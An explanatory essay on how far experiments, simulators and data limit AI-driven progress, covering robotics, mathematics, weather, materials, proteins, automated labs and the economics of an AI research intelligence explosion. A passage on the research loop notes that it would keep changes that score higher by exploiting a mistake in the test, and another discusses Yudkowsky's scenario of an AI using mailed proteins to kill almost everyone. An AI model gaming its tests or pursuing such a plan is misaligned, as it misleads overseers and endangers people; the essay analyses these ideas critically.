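Engineers have tried to give robots the same advantage as AlphaZero by building simulators of the physical world. The laws of motion are well known, but a simulator never exactly matches a real machine's friction, motors and sensors. One remedy is to vary these details at random during training, so that the real machine resembles one more variation. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to teach a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice in simulation. In the real world, the hand succeeded in 60% of attempts on scrambles of moderate difficulty and 20% on the hardest. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the training covered only how to handle the cube.

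Another remedy is to measure how the simulator differs from reality and correct it. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues trained a drone called Swift to fly a racing course in simulation, which took less than an hour on one workstation. They then flew the real drone, recorded how its movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulated ones, and added those differences to the simulator for a final round of training. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A small amount of real data was enough because the simulator was already nearly right. But Swift relied on conditions similar to those it had trained in, and unlike the human pilots it could not recover from a crash and continue.

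Driving is harder because other people are on the road. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), researchers at Apple trained a driving program without human driving data by having simulated cars drive 1.6 billion km among copies of themselves. The program then beat earlier methods on tests based on recordings of real traffic. That is better than Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast would suggest, and better than DORA's results among players trained on human games.

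It probably helps that many driving conventions, unlike those in Diplomacy, are public rules. The researchers could build lanes, traffic lights and penalties for collisions into the simulator, so the program did not have to work out which side of the road people use. The simulator also gave the program the positions of other vehicles, which a real car must work out from cameras and other sensors. The tests used recordings of real traffic but took place in simulation.

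Even a self-driving car that had learned everything in simulation would need to drive on real roads to show that it was safe. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. To be 95% confident that its cars do at least as well, a company would need them to drive about three times that distance, or 240 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would take four years. More computing power would not shorten that test, though the company could learn something sooner from more common events, such as minor collisions. Simulated miles could replace some of the real ones, but only if the company knew that rare accidents happened as often in its simulator as on the road.

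## Mathematics, weather and laboratory science

Mathematics is the science closest to chess, because fixed rules decide whether each step of a proof is allowed. A computer can therefore check a finished proof without any contact with the world. Weather forecasters have to wait to see whether a forecast was right, and laboratory scientists usually have to build something and then wait for the result.

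### Mathematics: checking inside the machine

The first n odd numbers add up to n² (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). The claim holds for n = 1. If it holds for some n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it also holds for n + 1. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, somebody writes the claim and the argument in exact notation, and a small program accepts the argument only if every step follows from the rules. An AI can submit thousands of attempts and learn at once whether each one worked.

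In principle, a computer could find a proof of any provable statement without further information, by checking every possible text in order of length. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols, so a practical program needs to guess well. Current models learned much of that skill from proofs that people wrote.

AI models have improved very quickly at mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best score was about 5% of 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath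 problems and cut Tier 4 to 43, so the two scores come from different sets. Although the checking was automatic, people had written the problems and made many mistakes. FrontierMath also checks only the final answer, which a model can reach by a faulty argument.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. There was roughly one family for every eleven problems, so the model probably failed on most of them or produced something too minor to publish, but a field with reliable checks can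 tolerate that failure rate.

The checks are incomplete, however. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof, and revised 14 others. Mathematicians had not yet confirmed the most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts. OpenAI did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

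Even a Lean proof leaves work for people. Lean checks that an argument establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If a theorem is about all networks with some property, and the property is accidentally defined so that no network has it, Lean would accept a trivial proof. Readers also want to understand why a result is true. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician tried to read the manuscript on a favourite problem of his and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it in the bin.

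In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the model relied on other people's unpublished work as well as computing power, though this would not affect the proof's validity.

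### Weather: errors in the starting measurements

A forecasting program starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change. The estimate is never exact, because instruments have errors and don't cover every place. Two atmospheres that differ only slightly will develop different weather. If the difference doubles every d days, a starting error E₀ grows after t days to

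E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t/d)

This continues until the two atmospheres are no more alike than any two days of the same season.

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useful until its error reaches a fixed limit. A forecast that stays useful ten days longer goes through five more doublings, so its starting error must be 2⁵ = 32 times smaller. If forecasters reduced that error only by averaging more readings, they would need 32², or about 1,000, times as many.

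A faster computer can't make up for limited weather measurements. Many starting states fit all the measurements equally well but lead to different weather after ten days. Forecasters run forecasts from many of these states to see how much the results differ, but the measurements don't show which state is the real one.

Two days is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time, though early estimates were longer. *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error* (Buizza, 2010) reviews the main estimates. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

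| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Reduction in starting error needed for ten more days |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, 1966 | 5 days | 4 times |
| More detailed model with moisture, 1969 | 3 days | 10 times |
| European operational forecasts, 1982 | 1.85 days | 42 times |
| European operational forecasts, winter 2000/01, second day | 1.42 days | 132 times |

Buizza attributes the latest drop to models that simulate small-scale activity more realistically. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of 1.5 to 2.3 days for current AI weather models.

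If anything, these reductions are too small, because very small errors grow fastest. Errors in structures the size of a thunderstorm double within minutes, according to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026). Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded this field, used the fast growth of small errors to argue that forecasts have a limit however good the measurements are. Suppose that measuring details half as large would add a day to the forecast, and each further halving would add half as much time as the one before. The total gain could then never exceed two days. Meteorologists have usually put the limit on forecasts at around two weeks.

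Buizza also tested how extra computing affects forecasts. He ran forecasts for 90 days in the winter of 2007/08 on six versions of the European model, with grid spacings from 210 km down to 25 km. All six started from the same estimate of the atmosphere. The finest version needed about 350 times as much computing as the coarsest. It was much more accurate up to about the third day, only somewhat better around the seventh, and no better at long range. Buizza notes that a finer model might also have improved the starting estimate, an effect his test did not measure.

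### Testing the two-week limit

Better methods can still get much more out of old measurements. Sceptics once estimated that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, assuming that a forecaster looks for an earlier day that closely resembles today. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that current AI models, which learned from about 40 years of records, beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The models learn a general rule for how one day's pattern turns into the next, and they can apply what happened in one region to another. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people underestimate how much a good reasoner can infer from existing data. Passive data are enough here partly because the atmosphere doesn't respond to forecasts.

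Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used one of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to test the two-week limit. They made a forecast starting on a date in 2020 and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again, gradually lengthening the period they compared. Across 732 starting times, this cut the ten-day error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a set of 61 forecasts adjusted against 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

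Each adjustment to the starting state took about four hours on one graphics processor, but it used later observations of the weather being predicted, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Vonich and Hakim say that finding improved starting states in real time remains an open question.

Vonich and Hakim still see the result as a sign that large weather patterns may be predictable well beyond two weeks, since the adjusted forecasts followed the real weather. But the adjustments could also have been compensating for GraphCast's faults. When they gave the adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error on the fourth day fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they then left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's parameters instead, which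 improved the forecasts about as much. Better forecasts alone therefore don't show whether the measurements or the model were wrong. When they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, the gap between the two models' gains narrowed from 64% to 10%. Those changes are more likely to be real corrections to the measurements.

Another reason for caution is that tiny errors in AI weather models don't show the explosive growth that Lorenz described, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. In the one-hour version, small errors grew almost as fast as in a physics-based model, and useful forecasts lasted 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Leaving out detail made the large-scale forecasts better, but it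 may also make GraphCast easier to steer for a month than the real atmosphere would be. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that no network design can replace information missing from the training data.

### Kelly's "thinkism" and the replies

A weather forecaster can find out whether today's forecast was right by waiting a day, but a biologist has to run a trial to find out whether a drug slows ageing. Kelly bases his essay on problems like the biologist's. He imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on a particular day in 2045 and expects little to happen the next day. The scenario he rejects is close to Yudkowsky's story of proteins ordered by email.

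Kelly thinks that this confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the literature and thinking about it, because many of the necessary experiments haven't been done and a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepts that an AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask.

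*Think Twice* (2013), a reply on a futurist blog, argues that the literature may contain more than people have noticed. The ancient Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but no one saw cells through a microscope until the seventeenth century. These examples show that a discovery can be delayed because no one has had the idea, but not that the idea would have been enough, since balloonists also had to build balloons and find out which ones flew.

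The reply also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already knew what he looked like, and someone who had never seen him could not have got his name from the picture. Choosing among 10,000 familiar faces takes only about 13 bits, so the picture held more than enough information to pick him out.

The reply's most practical argument is that an AI could run experiments faster, make them more efficient, run many in parallel and choose them better. Suppose a laboratory wants to test 1,000 drugs on mice, and each test takes two years. With enough mice, the tests can all run at once and take two years instead of 2,000. But if each round of drugs depends on the results of the last, five rounds still take ten years. An AI that chose drugs better might need only three rounds. It might also find a blood test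 that predicts the result after a month, but checking that the blood test works would first take two years.

Simulation might avoid some of the waiting. Another critic of the singularity idea, who had worked with programs that evolve designs by trial and selection, objected that such programs learn about the real world only as far as their simulators are accurate. The critic cited the computer scientist John Koza, who had spent about 20 years on these methods and produced about 20 useful inventions, largely in electronics, where simulation is easy. One reply was that the physical limits on computing are too remote to matter. That is a good argument that computers will keep getting faster, but running an inaccurate simulator faster does not make it accurate.

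### Why matter is hard to calculate

Physicists know the equation that governs electrons, so a simulator of ordinary matter could in principle be almost exact. But nobody can solve that equation exactly for most materials, as titotal, the computational physicist who disputed the claim about the apple, explains in a later post.

Electrons repel one another, so a calculation can't treat them separately. The Schrödinger equation describes them with a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Suppose we divide space into 10 points in each of three directions. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, and two have a million possible arrangements. The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store the wavefunction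 in this form, and a computer with a thousand times more memory could handle only one more electron.

Physicists therefore use approximations. titotal compares two of them on the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons in a material can't have, which determines the colour of an LED, for example. A fast method called LDA treats the electrons as if they were spread out evenly, and often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A method called GW represents their interaction better. In a comparison from 2006, it was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. GW is also much slower for large systems. titotal supposes that LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer with 128 cores, and ignores some differences between the two programs:

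| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The time a GW calculation takes grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a thousand times more computing power would allow only about 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time.

This rules out the most direct method, but cleverer ones may still work. titotal accepts that machine learning might help and quantum computers might solve some of these problems, and says the limits are still unknown. Nobody has shown that an accuracy of 1% is unattainable for ordinary materials.

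But even a perfect method would calculate the properties of an ideal material. To give the band gap of a particular block of silicon, the calculation would also need the block's impurities and temperature, which can only be found by measuring that block.

Approximate calculations still help researchers decide what to measure. A crude simulation can rule out 90% of a long list of candidate materials, a slower one can narrow down the rest, and a laboratory then makes only the few that remain.

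titotal also applies the argument to Yudkowsky's scenario of proteins ordered by mail, and puts the chance that at least one step can't be calculated in practice above 99%. That number is a guess, and titotal says so. It also concerns a very demanding plan, which must kill almost everyone at nearly the same moment. The more useful point is that an AI that has to experiment needs more time, and people may notice what it is doing.

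### Predicting the shapes of proteins

Protein-structure prediction looks like an exception to titotal's pessimism, because AlphaFold 2 can predict the shape of many proteins in minutes. But it does this by comparing the protein with related ones from other species, not by simulating atoms as the chain folds. Suppose two amino acids far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein, one positively charged and the other negatively charged. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein, so surviving species tend to be those where the other charge has reversed too. Positions that change together are therefore probably close to each other. DNA databases contain the results of a vast number of these accidental trials.

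AlphaFold 2 learned to turn these patterns into shapes by training on about 170,000 measured structures. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes were not yet public, its median score was about 92 out of 100. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The managers of the public archive have used an average cost of $100,000 per measured structure. At that rate, the training examples would have cost about $17 billion.

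AlphaFold is least reliable for proteins with few known relatives. Researchers can't tell from a correct shape how fast an enzyme works or whether a cell will tolerate it, so they still have to test both in the laboratory.

### AI systems that choose and run experiments

In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025), a team of language-model agents designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents chose the software, including a version of AlphaFold, and produced 92 designs. Human scientists made and tested them, and two showed improved binding to recent variants. Narrowing the candidates to 92 saved a great deal of laboratory work, but scientists still needed laboratory tests to identify the two.

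In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. GPT-5 proposed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and robots prepared them, measured them and returned the results. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost from $698 per gram, the previous best, to $422. The robots could test thousands of mixtures at once, as *Think Twice* had suggested, but GPT-5 had only a few chances to learn from the results. It also had access to the web and relevant papers when it set the record, so the laboratory was not its only source of information. The companies tested just one protein, and people still had to help with the laboratory work.

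Automated feedback is useful only if the system interprets it correctly. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They attributed the mistaken claim partly to software that had misread X-ray measurements.

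A case from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate an AI's contribution from that of the people who ran the experiments. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic credited its model Claude with helping to discover an enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since Claude may have noticed something in the findings that the group had missed. But if the group is right, Claude was working from years of laboratory research. To judge what the computation added, we would need to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude then proposed.

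## AI research inside a data centre

An AI agent that is trying to improve an AI system can run its experiments inside a sealed data centre, because the thing it is testing is a program. It can change the code, run it and measure the result on the machines it already occupies. In biology, an AI has to wait for somebody to test its ideas in a laboratory. The agent's ability to run its own experiments is evidence against the view that an AI without internet access can't learn anything new.

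### Writing code, running it and reading the score

Suppose an agent suspects that a different learning schedule (the plan for how quickly a model adjusts its parameters) would make training more efficient. It can test this as follows.

1. It adds the new schedule to the training code.
2. It trains two small models on the same data for the same length of time, one with the new schedule and one with the old.
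3. It measures how well each model predicts text that neither has seen.
4. It keeps the change if the new model does better, and otherwise tries another idea.
5. Every so often, it tests all the changes it has kept on a larger model.

In each round of experiments, the agent can change one line of code, keep everything else the same, and quickly see the result. This avoids most of the problems of learning cause and effect from records.

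But gathering this evidence takes computing power. Two models trained with the same code from different random starting points get slightly different scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the new schedule improves them by 0.005. The agent would need about 290 pairs of runs before the average difference reached three times its standard error. Large models take more computing power to test, and results from small models don't always hold for large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for basic training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. An agent that tested only small models would probably miss some good ideas.

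A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun works in much the same way. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The technology site The Decoder reports that 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster, which is about 4% each on average. METR, a nonprofit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work, so even experienced people can't predict the results well. METR also had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

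### What the loop can and can't teach

An agent in this loop can learn which training method uses fewer chips, which version of a program runs faster and which model scores higher on a test with known answers. In one early success, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve discovered algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

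The agent can't learn whether people in Leeds will pay £60 for a lock, or whether a new drug is safe, because nothing in the data centre depends on the answer. It also can't learn whether its test measures what people want, so if a model scores higher by exploiting a mistake in the test, the loop will keep the change.

The loop can, however, produce a better learner. An improved model would still need customer data to estimate how many locks would sell in Leeds, but 50 customers might be enough for a good estimate, rather than 500. The number needed can't fall below a limit set by how much information each customer's choice contains.

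Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms without a similar acceleration elsewhere. They admit that the division is less clear in practice, since narrow progress would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, such as coding and parts of mathematics, and might eventually spread further.

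AI research also differs from biology in that an experiment on a neural network is a calculation. The code, the data and the random starting numbers determine the result, apart from small hardware effects. The experiment brings in no information from outside, so an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power wouldn't need to run it. But for a real agent, running it is usually the most efficient way to get the answer. The dispute here is therefore about how much computing power research needs, and how much of it careful thought could save.

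### A formula for thinking and experiments

Economists describe the trade-off with a formula they also use for workers and machines:

Y = (a T^r + (1 − a) E^r)^(1/r)

T is the amount of thinking that people and AIs do, E is the computing power spent on experiments, and Y is research output, meaning the speed of progress. The number a sets the weight of thinking, and r sets how easily thinking can replace experiments. Some economists use the "elasticity of substitution" σ instead of r, where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

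The formula is easiest to understand when r is −1 and a is 0.5. It then describes a project that spends half its time thinking and half running experiments, one after the other. Even infinitely fast thinking would only remove the first half, making the project twice as fast. For any negative r, T^r shrinks towards zero as T grows, so Y approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/r) if E stays at 1. The table shows how much research output rises when thinking increases but computing power for experiments does not, with a at 0.5.

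| r | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

The rows differ little at first. Someone who had only seen thinking increase tenfold could easily confuse r = −0.2 with r = 0, although only r = −0.2 has a ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on a, which is largely a guess. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies spend efficiently, an input's share of spending indicates how much a small increase in that input would add, so a might be nearer one third. That would lower the ceiling for r = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6. One critic of these calculations points out that 0.5 assumes laboratories are equally short of thinking and computing power today,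 which would be an astonishing coincidence because their computing power has grown much faster than their staff.

### Estimates of r

Epoch AI argued that the need for experiments could soon limit an acceleration driven by software alone. It cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That value makes r about −0.4 and the ceiling less than six.

Tom Davidson disputes this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He reports that economists' estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would give ceilings from about 2 to 100, but doubts that they apply to AI research. Most of the estimates cover short periods in which the ratio of workers to machines changes by a factor of about two. An AI workforce could grow by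 many orders of magnitude, think faster and become smarter, and it would have time to reorganise research around whatever was plentiful. Over longer periods, economists tend to find values of r closer to zero. Davidson also suggests that trillions of superintelligent researchers using today's chips could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. He thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible, and his best guess for r is between −0.2 and 0.

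Davidson also objects that E would not stay fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips. A sceptic would answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those because laboratories use the savings to train more capable models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen greatly over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. This is a good reply, although the number of researchers rose over the same period, which may have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

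Davidson lists his reasons roughly from least to most important, and the last is that there may be several routes to superintelligence. In the formula, a negative r means that a shortage of one input can hold back all progress. But laboratories might advance by learning from small experiments, designing better experiments or improving the software around a model, and Davidson expects them to choose the route that makes the best use of plentiful thinking. Computing power would then be a firm limit only if every route ran short of it.

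The economists Whitfill and Wu tried to measure r in AI research itself. If wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company should use more computing per employee, and σ can be estimated from the size of the shift. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated a σ of 2.58, meaning that when labour became twice as expensive relative to computing, companies used about six times as much computing per employee. That corresponds to an r of about 0.6, so there would be no ceiling. When they counted experiments close in size to the largest models instead of raw computing power, the same data supported the opposite conclusion. The new estimate was −0.10, and although a negative σ is impossible in the model, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is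 useless without more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training its models. That assumption also sets the number of large experiments, and they say their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is nine times as much for experiments as for final training, though the two figures may define research differently. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but this change took the estimate below 1, the value that separates a ceiling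 from no ceiling.

Even without a ceiling, progress might slow because good ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that progress can accelerate without limit only if the gains from extra research effort outweigh this difficulty. If there is a ceiling, such acceleration would require ideas to become so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could set it off alone, which they find fairly implausible.

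*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI thinking can replace human thinking, leaving aside the question of experiments. Its model separates AI that uses less computing for the same work from AI that can do more kinds of work. In the simplest case, where tasks follow one another, if AIs could do 95% of a research project and people had to do the rest, even infinitely fast AIs would make the project at most 20 times faster. If AIs could do 98%, the limit would rise to 50 times.

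Forecasts vary. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, by at least 100,000 in under a year. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Both estimates are judgements based on uncertain models.

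### What AI companies report, and an outside test

By late 2026 agents were doing a large part of the work in AI companies, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also reports that it has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast.

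Earlier, in June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how quickly AI systems had learned to rerun the code behind published papers and confirm the results. Their scores on CORE-Bench, a test of this skill, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic also says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's bottleneck is now the people who review that code.

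OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced a chart from OpenAI's report showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise after July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart measures how much researchers use AI, but not how much more they discover.

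Outsiders have tested whether agents can do research without help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' own authors judged that they made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, the graders had their own answers in mind, and AI companies have since released stronger models. But the result is consistent with the companies' own tests, in which, Cunningham and colleagues note, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem but often failed at complex debugging. Unlike an optimisation problem, which gives the agent a number to improve, an open question requires it to decide what would count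 as an answer.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think agents are finding only the easiest improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, early success is weak evidence of how well agents will do when only the harder improvements remain.

### Is the loop strong enough to speed itself up?

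Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a bigger one. Two of the authors, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, explain in a note for METR (2026) that METR needs forecasts of AI capabilities to assess risk, so they want to know whether to expect an acceleration.

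The paper estimates that, in the long run, a 1% increase in research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. A 10% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.6 points. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates that each point makes research about 9% more productive. The 0.6 points therefore raise productivity by 5% to 6%, which eventually improves algorithms by the same amount. The next round brings about 3%, and the gains die away. For the gains to sustain themselves, each point would have to raise productivity by about 15%.

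The paper concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. It acknowledges that the calculation is fragile, because self-reported productivity is unreliable and companies publish little about how they divide their computing power. The calculation also assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, though the paper cites a newer estimate of ten times. If that estimate were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the current 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold rises.

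Crossing the threshold might also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the chips' time, and AI can improve only one. Training then can't get more than twice as fast, however good the AI becomes, until something improves the other process.

### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

These models assume that AI will improve through large amounts of research and computing. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects something very different. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet. His evidence is that the human brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet without modification the brain has learned farming, science and rocketry.

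Byrnes thinks that language models lack this method and will never reach superintelligence. Once somebody finds it, he expects that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. This would not require the AI to improve itself, because the hard part would already be done. He therefore thinks a small group could build a superintelligence in a world much like today's, with little warning.

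Byrnes says that a superintelligence would not already know everything, and that its strength would lie in finding things out. He doesn't claim that a "brain in a box in a basement" would work everything out in isolation. If it knew nothing about cryptocurrency, it might spend a day reading and experimenting with code, and end up understanding the subject better than any human expert. To do that, it would need material to read and a way to run experiments. The human brain shows that a very efficient learner is possible, but people learn over decades of acting in the world and talking to others. Byrnes expects training to take only a few weeks, partly because many copies could gain experience in parallel, but they would need a source of that experience. He compares the process to AlphaZero, which had an exact simulator of its games.

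One detailed reply to Byrnes argues that people would first build weaker, less efficient versions, run them on large clusters and combine them with language models, perhaps more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic adds that language models also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide, but took many years to develop. The critic estimates that even AlphaZero's method needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best players.

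Another critic accepts Byrnes's premise that a superintelligence would arrive suddenly, but thinks it would need at least a year of real-world experiments before it could do without human industry. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that the AI could rely on people in the meantime.

Byrnes also argues that language models gain their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text, so existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for them. The new mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against a strict ceiling, though a machine can check much of its own work in mathematics.

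### An explosion seen from outside

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes what participants in an intelligence explosion would experience from what outside observers would see. If every mind and simulated world in a data centre ran 1,000 times faster, the inhabitants would notice no change in their own lives, but the outside world would seem 1,000 times slower. A one-day test in an outside laboratory would feel to them like nearly three years.

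Hutter doubts that outsiders would recognise what was happening as intelligence. He suggests that it might look like a physical phenomenon, similar to a black hole watched from a safe distance, and that the activity of an ever more intelligent society might become indistinguishable from noise. Perfect compression makes a message look random to anyone who can't decode it, because it removes every predictable pattern.

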